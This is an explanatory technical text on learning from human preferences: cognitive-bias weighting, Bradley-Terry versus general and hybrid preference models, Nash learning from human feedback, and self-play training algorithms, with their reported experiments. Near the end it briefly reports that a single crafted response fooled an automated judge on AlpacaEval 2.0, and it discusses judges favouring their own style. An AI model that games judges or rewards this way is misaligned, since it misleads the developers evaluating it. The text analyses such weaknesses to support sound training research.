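A developer can also keep every label but trust some of them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a reliability number $w$ to the Bradley-Terry formula (they call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the policy's training objective):

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(w\,(r(A)-r(B))\big),\qquad w=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big).$$

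Here $D$ is an LLM judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The threshold $\theta$ sets where trust begins to fall, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three annotators choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right one, an ordinary fit puts the wrong answer 1.10 ahead. If the judge gives the wrong choices a $D$ of 0.8 and the right one a $D$ of 0.2, then with $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$ their reliabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, and the best fit puts the right answer about 2.6 ahead.

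The method works here because the two choices have different reliabilities. If every label on a pair had the same low reliability, the score gap would grow instead of shrinking. For example, if 70% of annotators choose A and every label has a $w$ of 0.5, the best-fitting gap doubles from 0.85 to 1.69, because under the model annotators' choices understate the true difference. Horter and colleagues avoid this by asking the judge about the response the annotator chose, not about whether the question tends to cause bias. This also preserves the labels of people who resist a misleading question.

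Horter and colleagues report that models trained this way choose the unbiased response more often, even when most labels are biased, without getting worse at unrelated tasks. However, the researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of collecting them from annotators. They took test questions from two collections about cognitive biases and, by default, marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. For the larger collection, they also used 20 checked examples of each type of bias to find where the judge had the direction backwards, and reversed its estimates there.

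Unlike a filter for cycles, this approach could catch a bias that behaves like a score, such as a preference for length, because the judge looks at the content. It also gives the judge a lot of power. In the Linda example, the judge's opinion overturned a majority of three to one. Probability theory justifies overturning that majority, but no theorem determines how cautious or friendly an answer should be. If a judge mistakes a taste for a bias, the method can erase the taste as effectively as it would a real bias.

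### Voting on each pair

The simplest fix is to collect several labels on each pair and keep the majority label. Xiao and colleagues showed that this tends to preserve a response that beats all the others. Liu and colleagues object that voting on each pair separately ignores what the other pairs imply. But treating pairs separately is also the main advantage of voting, because it lets voting reduce random errors without assuming that the underlying preferences are transitive.

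Voting can even help to find out whether a cycle is noise. The table compares the earlier case in which Bradley-Terry holds exactly with the cycle in which each response wins two-thirds of the time. It assumes independent labels and shows how often the verdicts on three responses form a cycle:

| Votes per pair | Bradley-Terry holds | Two-thirds cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 42% |
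| 9 | 1.5% | 63% |

If cycles become rarer as the developer adds votes, they were probably random errors. If they become more common, the majorities form a cycle. Disagreement between annotators, a rule that individual annotators follow, or a fixed order on the screen could each cause the second result, so the developer also has to vary the order and ask the same people about all three pairs.

Majority voting discards the size of each majority, so a developer who cares about the minority should keep the individual votes, even if training uses only the majority label.

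### Models that read both responses

A model that represents cycles has to predict a result for each pair directly. The simplest way is to put the prompt and both responses into one text and train a language model to predict which response the annotator preferred. The model can then use features that exist only in the comparison, such as two answers giving different dates for the same battle, and its predictions don't have to fit a ranking.

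In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe two drawbacks of pair-reading models. The first is the amount of compute they need. A reward model reads each response once, so it needs 64 readings to compare 64 responses. A pair-reading model needs 2,016, one for each pair, and twice as many if it reads each pair in both orders.

The second drawback is that the prediction depends on which response comes first. A language model processes text from left to right, so swapping the responses changes the calculation. Shuffling the order in the training data reduces this effect, but Zhang and colleagues say the output is still highly asymmetric. A developer can run the model in both orders and average the log odds, which makes the two predictions consistent but doubles the computation.

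### Responses as directions

Zhang and colleagues propose a general preference model that needs only one reading per response. Where a reward model gives each response a single number, theirs gives it a list of numbers, a vector. In the simplest version, response A has the vector $(a_1,a_2)$, response B has $(b_1,b_2)$, and the log odds of A beating B are

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1.$$

If both vectors have length 1, this equals the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise, so A beats B if B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the result doesn't depend on which response comes first, and every response ties with itself.

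Three vectors 120 degrees apart reproduce rock-paper-scissors:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For rock against scissors, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, so rock wins 70% of the time. Scissors against paper gives (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and paper against rock also gives 0.87. The cycle sum is 2.6. The model multiplies the result by a factor it calculates from the prompt, so that cycles can be stronger on some prompts than on others. With a factor of 5, each winner would win 98.7% of the time.

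The full model uses vectors with $2k$ numbers, two for each of $k$ planes. It applies the formula in each plane and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough planes, such vectors can reproduce any table of log odds. For ten responses, five planes are enough. The theorem does not guarantee that a network will find these vectors from a limited number of labels or predict new responses well.

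Bradley-Terry is a special case of this formula. If every response has the vector $(r,1)$, where $r$ is its score, the log odds are the difference between the two scores. This requires vectors of different lengths. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which traces the idea to older work on utility theory, describes a version in which every vector has length 1. In a single plane, that version can represent a ranking but not exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. For example, if A, B and C are at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the log odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.87 for A over C. Bradley-Terry would require the last value to be 1, the sum of the first two.

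### Adding a score back

Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) that the general preference model struggles when preferences contain both a cycle and a clear favourite. Suppose a fourth throw, dynamite, beats rock, paper and scissors. No vector for dynamite can represent this in a single plane, because the other three vectors add up to (0, 0). Dynamite's log odds against them therefore add up to zero and cannot all be positive. A second plane solves the problem, with the three original throws sharing one direction and dynamite pointing a quarter turn clockwise from it.

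Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle cannot be represented together with such a favourite. Their proof shows something weaker, that one cannot always add a favourite to a cycle whose vectors are already fixed. It takes a cycle whose vectors are the same in every plane and shows that no vector for the favourite can beat every member of the cycle. With two or more planes, one could instead put the whole cycle in the first plane, lengthening its vectors to preserve the log odds, and use the second plane for the favourite, as in their earlier construction.

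Their solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the formula:

$$\text{log odds of A beating B}=r(A)-r(B)+s(A,B).$$

If dynamite's score is 2 higher than the others' and its vector points the same way as rock's, it beats rock 88% of the time, scissors 95% and paper 76%. The three original throws have equal scores, so their cycle does not change. Even if two planes can represent the same preferences without a score, the model may learn them more easily with a separate score for overall quality.

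The two parts separate cleanly into quality and cycles only if the vectors average to zero, but Huang and colleagues found an average of (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model. With a nonzero average, the second part alone can give a response positive log odds against the average opponent, an advantage the score is meant to capture. The size of the second part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

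Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same public preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model, one plane | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference model, two planes | 56.40% | 69.69% |
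| Hybrid, one plane | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, two planes | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The hybrid model beats the best alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. The general preference model without a score does not reliably beat Bradley-Terry here, although it did on the older RewardBench, both in the original paper and when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison.

The results have no error bars, and small design changes had effects about as large as the reported gains. When Huang and colleagues dropped the requirement that vectors have length 1 from the two-plane hybrid with Llama, accuracy rose to 71.25%, higher than any result in the table. They emphasise the gain on prompts with several equally good answers, but the percentages there are consistent with a test of only 102 prompts. If so, the hybrid beat the best alternative by one prompt for each base model.

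### Benchmarks without human cycles

RewardBench 2 cannot show whether a model has learned cycles in human preferences, because a reward model can get every ordinary question right by giving the correct response the highest score. The hybrid's gain could instead come from having more parameters, or from the way its extra component changes training.

The tests that do contain cycles use artificial ones. Huang and colleagues, following Zhang and colleagues, start from a dataset that rates each response on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They look for three responses where A is better than B on one quality, B is better than C on another, and C is better than A on a third. They then treat these as overall preferences, although nobody stated them. An annotator who considered all the qualities in every comparison might have ranked the three responses without difficulty.

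On cyclic preference data, Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy for their model, while Bradley-Terry does no better than chance. When Huang and colleagues added a response that beats every response in the cycle, the one-plane general preference model failed to learn the cycle, and the hybrid reached higher accuracy than the two-plane version. These experiments confirm that the models can learn consistent cycles, but they don't show that human labels contain enough cycles to matter.

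A direct test would need people's labels on all three pairs for many prompts. The developer could train each model on some annotators' labels and measure how well it predicts the win rates among other annotators. A model that represents cycles would have to beat Bradley-Terry by more on those triples than on pairs that form no loop.

### When a flexible model learns the screen

Even that test would not show that the cycles are worth keeping, because a model that can fit any pattern also fits patterns that come from the presentation. In the earlier example of uneven attention, A is the best response and C the worst, but a preference for smoother text turns the labels into a cycle. A general preference model can reproduce that cycle exactly, and then no response beats both of the others. Bradley-Terry cannot fit the cycle, but with equal numbers of labels it ranks the responses in the correct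 order, A, B, C.

The simpler model is right here by luck. In the example from the previous section, B's large win over C outweighed its narrow loss to A, so Bradley-Terry wrongly ranked B first. A flexible model would have kept A's win over B. Neither kind of model can identify from the labels which differences annotators would still care about if they looked more carefully.

Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check, does not show whether a model has learned real preferences or the effects of the screen annotators used. If annotators saw all the pairs on the same kind of screen, learning its effects will also improve predictions of the held-out labels. A more informative check uses labels collected under different conditions, such as with the order reversed, with more time, or with each response rated separately. A flexible model that has learned real preferences should keep its advantage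 on these labels.

Where the dataset records the conditions, the developer can also give them to the model as inputs. The model can then learn how much a label depends on which response came first, or on whether the annotator had just seen a clearly worse version of one of them. When using the model, the developer sets these inputs to a neutral value. This removes the effect without deleting any labels, but only for conditions that the dataset records and that varied between annotators.

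## Training a policy when no response beats all others

A general preference model can represent a cycle, but the developer still has to choose what the policy should do about it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 70%. Whichever of the three responses the policy gives, annotators usually prefer another one.

A has the highest average win rate against the other two responses, at 60%, compared with 55% for C and 35% for B, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair would rank it first. But A loses to C 70% of the time. An alternative target from game theory is a policy that mixes the three responses in proportions chosen so that no other policy beats it more than half the time.

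### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a game between two policies. Each player chooses a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and the player whose response the annotator prefers wins. Policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ with probability

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y'),$$

where a response has a 50% chance against itself. A von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, neither can do better by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

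In the example, the von Neumann winner gives A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. The table shows how an opponent that always gives the same response does against it:

| Opponent always gives | Wins against A (1/7) | Wins against B (2/7) | Wins against C (4/7) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

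An opponent that mixes responses gets an average of these results, so it can't win more than half the time either.

For a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If B beats C 60% of the time, C beats A 70% of the time and A beats B 90% of the time, the margins over an even split are 10, 20 and 40 points, so the policy gives A, B and C in the ratio 10:20:40. B therefore appears twice as often as A, although it has the lowest Borda score. If the policy gave A more often, an opponent could win more than half the time by always giving C.

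A von Neumann winner always exists when the number of possible responses is finite. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee, whatever policy the second player chooses. The rules are the same for both players, so the second can also guarantee $v$, which limits the first to $1-v$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, $v$ equals this limit, so $v$ is one half. Chen, Zhou and colleagues make the same argument with matrices in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025).

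This guarantee covers only the worst case, not the average. Against an opponent that gives the three responses equally often, always answering A would win 57% of the time, while the von Neumann winner would win only 50%. Always answering A is better if the competing answers are spread evenly, but worse if they are mostly C.

The game can also favour a different policy from score maximisation even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. Suppose a developer must choose between a steady policy, whose responses always score 3, and an erratic one, whose responses score 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The erratic policy has the higher average score, 4, but the steady one wins 57% of comparisons, because very high scores raise an average without winning many more comparisons. Munos and colleagues give another example. The two methods conflict only when the developer's choice of policies is limited,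 since otherwise both would choose the response with the highest score.

### Majorities, copies and minorities

Voting theorists have studied the same mixture since the 1960s as the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the preference game produces a maximal lottery if each tie counts as half a win. Forced choices give the same result if indifferent annotators pick at random. They might not if one response always comes first, so the developer has to randomise the order.

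If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. In the earlier dataset where G made the reward model score R above B, the lottery still selects B, because B beats both R and G. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind that satisfies a probabilistic version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. That theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements.

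Independence of irrelevant alternatives is one of those requirements, but the probabilistic version is weaker than the condition defined at the start. It only guarantees that removing a response the lottery never selects leaves the lottery unchanged. Removing a response it does select can change which of the others is more likely. When A, B and C are all available, B is twice as likely as A, but when C is removed, the lottery always selects A.

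Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives to the other responses. Suppose the dataset also contains a copy of A, which ties with A and has the same win rates as A against B and C. A and its copy share A's probability of 1/7, and B and C keep theirs. Borda rankings, however, can change. A's average win rate falls to 57% because it ties with its copy, and C's rises to 60% because it usually beats both, so C moves into first place.

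A near-copy with a small correction also causes no trouble. If a version of A without a typing error beats the original 98% of the time and does as well as the original against B and C, it gets A's entire 1/7 share and the original gets none. Bradley-Terry scores cannot fit these results, just as they cannot fit Savage's example of the pony and bicycles.

The game preserves minority preferences only in certain cases. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others by a majority. A mixed equilibrium uses at least three responses. So if there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer one, the game always selects that one.

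They also prove that a response that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Like their result on cycles, this result comes from chance majorities in small panels, so a policy that mixes responses because of these majorities reflects sampling noise.

Munos and colleagues' example involves a real disagreement. Each of three groups cares about one pair of responses and is indifferent between the others:

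| Group | Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | second response over first |
| 2 | 35% | first response over third |
| 3 | 35% | third response over second |

A reward model gives the first response a slightly higher score, so a policy that fully maximises the score produces only that response. The equilibrium policy produces the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If group 1 grew to slightly more than a third, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to the second response, while the equilibrium percentages would shift by a few points.

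The shares of the mixture depend on the margins between responses and generally don't match the sizes of the groups. The 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 in the first example therefore don't mean that four people in seven favour C. A developer who wants each view to appear in proportion to the number of people who hold it needs a different target.

### What the penalty changes

Developers normally penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and Munos and colleagues do the same in the game. One reason is that a preference model predicts best on responses like those in its training data. Each player pays $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

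$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

This is the same formula as for a reward-trained policy, except that a response's win rate against the policy itself takes the place of its score. A win rate never exceeds 1, so a given value of $\beta$ has a different effect here than with a reward model. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibria are:

| Penalty $\beta$ | A | B | C | Win rate of the best opponent |
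|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14% | 29% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% | 54% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | 55% |
| very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% |

The penalised policy no longer has the guarantee that motivated the game. With $\beta=0.1$, an opponent that always answers C beats it 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this an unavoidable bias of methods that rely on the penalty.

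A strong penalty also brings back the problem with Borda scores. When the policy can barely change, the changes it does make depend on each response's average win rate against the starting model's responses. In the dataset with B, R and G, a policy trained with a penalty of 0.1 produces B 60% of the time and R 32%. With a penalty of 1, R leads B by 37% to 35%, because the policy still produces G often enough for R's high win rate against G to raise R's average.

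The same penalty can preserve a minority view that the game alone would eliminate. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the first response. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives each response equally often, it gives the first 73% of the time and the second 27%.

### Why self-play goes in circles

When there are only a few responses and the preference between every pair is known, a computer can find the equilibrium directly by linear programming. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so developers approach the equilibrium through training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, describes first fitting a preference model to the labels and then updating the policy in conservative steps. The steps are conservative because ordinary optimisation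 may not converge to the solution of a game.

The simplest approach is to train a policy against itself. Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPO), from 2024, does this in two steps, which Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, set out:

1. Give every response a reward equal to its win rate against the current policy.
2. Multiply each response's probability by $e^{\eta\times\text{reward}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

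When the three responses are equally likely, A has the highest win rate, at 57%. With a large step size of 10, the first update gives A a probability of 52%, B 10% and C 38%. Now that A is common, C wins 60% of the time, and the second update gives A 27%, B 1% and C 72%. Once C dominates, B's probability rises because B beats C, and then A's rises because A beats B, so the policy keeps circling the equilibrium without settling.

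With small enough steps, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. SPPO, a similarly named method from 2024, has the same kind of guarantee. In each round, it trains the model to match the updated probabilities as closely as possible.

Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, avoids the need for an average by changing the opponent. It first pulls the current policy $\pi_t$ part of the way back towards the starting model:

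$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}.$$

It then rewards each response for its win rate against this blended policy and starts the update from there:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

The pull towards a fixed point damps the circling, so the final policy itself converges to the penalised equilibrium. After $T$ updates with suitable step sizes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. For $\beta=0.1$, about 80,000 updates guarantee a divergence below 0.01. The guarantee weakens as the penalty shrinks, though actual convergence may be much faster. For a language model, the developer samples one response from the current policy and one from the blend, compares them with the preference model, and uses the result as the reward.

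In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) first calculate where an ordinary update would take the policy, then update the original policy using win rates against this look-ahead version. In the example, the look-ahead policy leans towards A, so the real update already favours C. The distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor with each update, which is much faster than Nash-MD's guarantee. Each update needs two sets of comparisons.

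Chen and colleagues study an older algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, that needs only one new set of win rates per round. The algorithm makes a provisional update with the previous round's win rates, then corrects that update with win rates against the provisional policy. They prove that, after an initial period, the algorithm approaches the equilibrium of the original game at a constant rate without any penalty.

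The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. A language model can produce countless gibberish responses that lose to any sensible answer, and no equilibrium would give them any probability. The condition also fails when one response beats all the others. The theorem therefore fits a cycle among a few good answers better than it fits the full set of responses a language model could write.

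The table compares these guarantees. The error is the best opponents' combined advantage in the original game, except for Nash-MD, where it is the divergence from the penalised equilibrium.

| Method | Plays against | What converges | Updates needed for error $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | current policy | average of all policies | about $1/\delta^2$ |
| Nash-MD | blend with starting model | final policy, penalised game | about $1/\delta$ |
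| EGPO | look-ahead policy | final policy | about $1/\delta$ |
| Optimistic weights | provisional policy | final policy | about $\log(1/\delta)$, if the condition holds |

All of these guarantees apply to policies with a separate adjustable probability for each response. A neural network changes many probabilities at once and learns from samples, so it may never try a response that would win. As a result, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, the regret of standard iterative training (the total shortfall that builds up during learning) can depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. They add a second policy that searches for responses able to beat the first, and prove that this removes the exponential dependence.

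### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues wanted a method that developers could run at scale with existing tools. In theory, their algorithm uses SPO's reward and fits the policy to it with a loss similar to that of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Estimating a win rate for every response would take too many comparisons, so the practical version replaces that step. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt it from the published description. Each of their three rounds has four steps:

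1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy and add one from a stronger model, the teacher.
2. Have an LLM judge score all six side by side, from 0 to 6.
3. Form pairs in which one response scores at least 5 and the other at least two points less. If the policy's response beats the teacher's, a gap of one point is enough. Mix in some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using the current policy as the new starting point.

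The practical version has lost most of its connection to the game. The judge gives each response a single number, and the preference in every pair follows those numbers, so the pairs for a prompt can never contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues note that the handling of intransitive preferences "was not tested", but the design rules out such preferences, so any improvement the method produces has to come from something else.

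Scoring six responses together also allows context effects. The teacher's average score fell from 4.86 in the first round to 4.26 in the third as the policy's own responses improved. The judge may have scored the teacher's responses lower because the others were better, as human judges do. But each round used different prompts, so harder prompts could also explain the fall.

### What the experiments measured

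The first results, now mainly of historical interest, come from Munos and colleagues, who trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. Against a conventional RLHF model, Nash-MD with a small pull towards the starting model won 60% of comparisons, plain self-play won 49%, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15%. That last policy beat the starting model 94% of the time, so learning to beat one fixed opponent carried over poorly to another. Munos and colleagues say that these experiments do not show that either their approach or RLHF is superior, because the two approaches learned from different models and nobody tuned the settings thoroughly.

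Rosset and colleagues reported the best-known early result in 2024. Their method raised the length-adjusted win rate of a seven-billion-parameter model against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo also scored the training responses and acted as the teacher.

Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with five versions of other game-theoretic methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. A second Gemma model supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation. EGPO's two best checkpoints won 77% of comparisons with the starting model. Nash-MD's two best won 73%, and the two best from magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), another method with guarantees for the final policy, won 70% to 72%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time and MPO 51% to 53% of the time.

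Zhou and colleagues trained every method for the same number of passes through the data, although EGPO does about twice as much computation per update. The implementation mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Nash-MD from a public software library had a 55% win rate against the starting model, compared with 73% for their own version. They didn't include a reward-model baseline, so the experiment ranks game-theoretic methods but doesn't show whether any of them beats the standard approach.

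They also report intransitivity among the trained models. MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model, but beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons. MPO beat both Nash-MD and the starting model, so the three do not form a cycle. The cycle sum for one pair of checkpoints is about 0.16, a mild departure from Bradley-Terry that could be partly noise.

Of the experiments discussed here, only one by Maura-Rivero and colleagues has a known cycle. Their reward-trained policy always answered green, while the policy they trained with SPO on the same preferences gave each colour about a third of the time, as the theory predicts. This shows that a language model can learn to randomise over three one-word answers, but essays are a much harder case because they can be worded in countless ways.

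### Cycles or fresh samples

Game-theoretic training has a different target from a single round of DPO, and it also generates new responses from the current policy, collects new judgements on them and repeats the process. The new responses, the new judgements or the repetition could each improve a model even if the preferences contain no cycles.

Tsai and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 2024 and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o also acting as judge and teacher:

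| Training | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, three rounds | 43.9% |
| The same, with one new sample per prompt instead of five | 44.9% |
| The same, without the teacher's responses | 37.0% |
| The same, without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% |

A separate main run of the full method reached 45.3%. Without the teacher's responses, the method did no better than DPO on a fixed dataset. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from imitating GPT-4o's answers where the judge, which is also GPT-4o, prefers them. The comparison with DPO isn't controlled, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training. The run without earlier pairs also began from a different checkpoint, but a matching run from that checkpoint reached 44.9%, so those pairs appear to matter.

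Differences in response length make these results harder to interpret. The full run's responses averaged 5,324 characters, about twice as many as in the run without the teacher's responses, and without the length adjustment the two win rates were nearly equal (41.8% and 40.9%). With Mistral 7B, the average length grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds. Each configuration was also run only once, so chance accounts for an unknown share of the differences between them.

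Other work that Tsai and colleagues cite suggests that fresh samples improve training, and its findings don't depend on treating training as a game. In 2024, Tang and colleagues concluded that training on the policy's own current responses explained the advantage of online over offline methods better than data quality or coverage did. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the samples only every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them continuously, and much better than never refreshing them.

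A method can also score well on AlpacaEval 2.0 without treating training as a game. SimPO, which assumes one score per response, raised a Llama 3 8B model to 44.7% on the public leaderboard. INPO, a game-theoretic method, reached 42.6% with a Llama 3 8B model. The two started from different versions of Llama, so these figures don't show that SimPO is better.

Refitting an ordinary reward model on fresh samples can give it some of the game's advantages. Suppose a developer repeatedly draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, collects labels and refits the Bradley-Terry scores. As shown earlier, the fit must match each response's total number of wins. When the opponents come from the current policy, those totals measure each response's win rate against that policy, so the refitted scores rank responses exactly as SPO's rewards do. In the example, once A has become common, the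 new scores put C first. The two methods' updates still differ in size, but they push the policy in similar directions.

As Munos and colleagues point out, a perfect pairwise preference model predicts the same result for two responses whatever else is in the dataset, so the developer can keep it from round to round instead of fitting new scores each time. In practice, the developer still needs to collect new labels when the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the preference model's training data.

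To isolate the benefit of handling cycles, a developer would have to compare a method that refits scores with one that uses pairwise win rates, giving both the same fresh responses, labels and number of rounds. If handling cycles helps, the win-rate method's advantage should be larger on prompts where human majorities form a cycle than on other prompts. None of the language model experiments above includes this comparison.

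### When the preferences are wrong

In these experiments, a language model supplies or stands in for the preferences that define the equilibrium, so its biases can make the equilibrium worse. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. Their measure averaged about 24% when the judge and the data source were the same model, and 3% to 9% when they were different models from the same family. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B for the scoring step, the 8B model kept 62% of its gain. The other 38% may have come from GPT-4o's better scoring or from its preference for its own style.

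A judge's error can also determine the whole equilibrium. If a judge slightly prefers some meaningless text to every real answer, that text beats all other responses, and the equilibrium policy of the unpenalised game always produces it. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that one fixed, crafted response, given to every prompt, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A reward model can have the same weakness. In both cases, a penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to responses the starting model would give.

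Biases in human labels also carry over to the policy. In the earlier example where annotators rewarded length, the longest response won every comparison although it was the worst. A policy trained on the game would always give that response, as would one trained to maximize a reward model's score.

Sometimes the game does worse than a reward model. In the earlier example, where uneven attention and a preference for smooth text produced a cycle, Bradley-Terry scores still ranked the best response, A, first. The von Neumann winner returns B about half the time and A and C about a quarter each. The game treats the cycle as if no answer were best, although careless reading caused it. A developer who suspects careless reading should correct the labels before choosing a training method.

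### Different answers for different users

When the equilibrium is a mixture, two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and so can one person who asks twice. Language models already vary their answers when they sample. Variety may be welcome in poems or holiday suggestions, but it is harder to defend when the responses give conflicting medical advice, even if annotators' preferences between them form a cycle.

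The developer could instead always give the most likely response, but then the guarantee would no longer hold. In the first example, that response is C, which loses to B 60% of the time. C still has the best worst case of the three fixed choices, since A can lose 70% of the time and B 90%.

Deployment settings can accidentally remove the mixture a policy has learned, because sampling at a very low temperature almost always produces the most likely continuation. Tsai and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.001, so their tests could not have detected useful randomisation. A developer who trains towards a mixture has to sample from the policy at its normal temperature, both in tests and in use.

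### When one response does beat all others

If scores fit the preferences exactly, the highest-scoring response beats every other one. The unpenalised game then selects the same response as the reward model, so using the game has no benefit. The two select different responses only when the scores fit the preferences badly enough to affect the top of the ranking.

Even then there may be no cycle. In the earlier example with 20 responses, the reward model ranked R first although B beat every other response. The game selects B without mixing. A developer who only wants this result can look in a small set for a response that beats every other by majority, and use the full game only when there is none.

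Whether B is the better answer depends on more than how many majority comparisons it wins. A response that 51% of people slightly prefer wins its comparison even if the other 49% find it useless, because a pairwise label does not record how strongly anyone prefers a response. Borda scores don't solve this, since they also count only wins. But they can favour a compromise that nobody ranks last, such as red in the earlier example where a majority ranked blue first. A developer might reasonably want that compromise.
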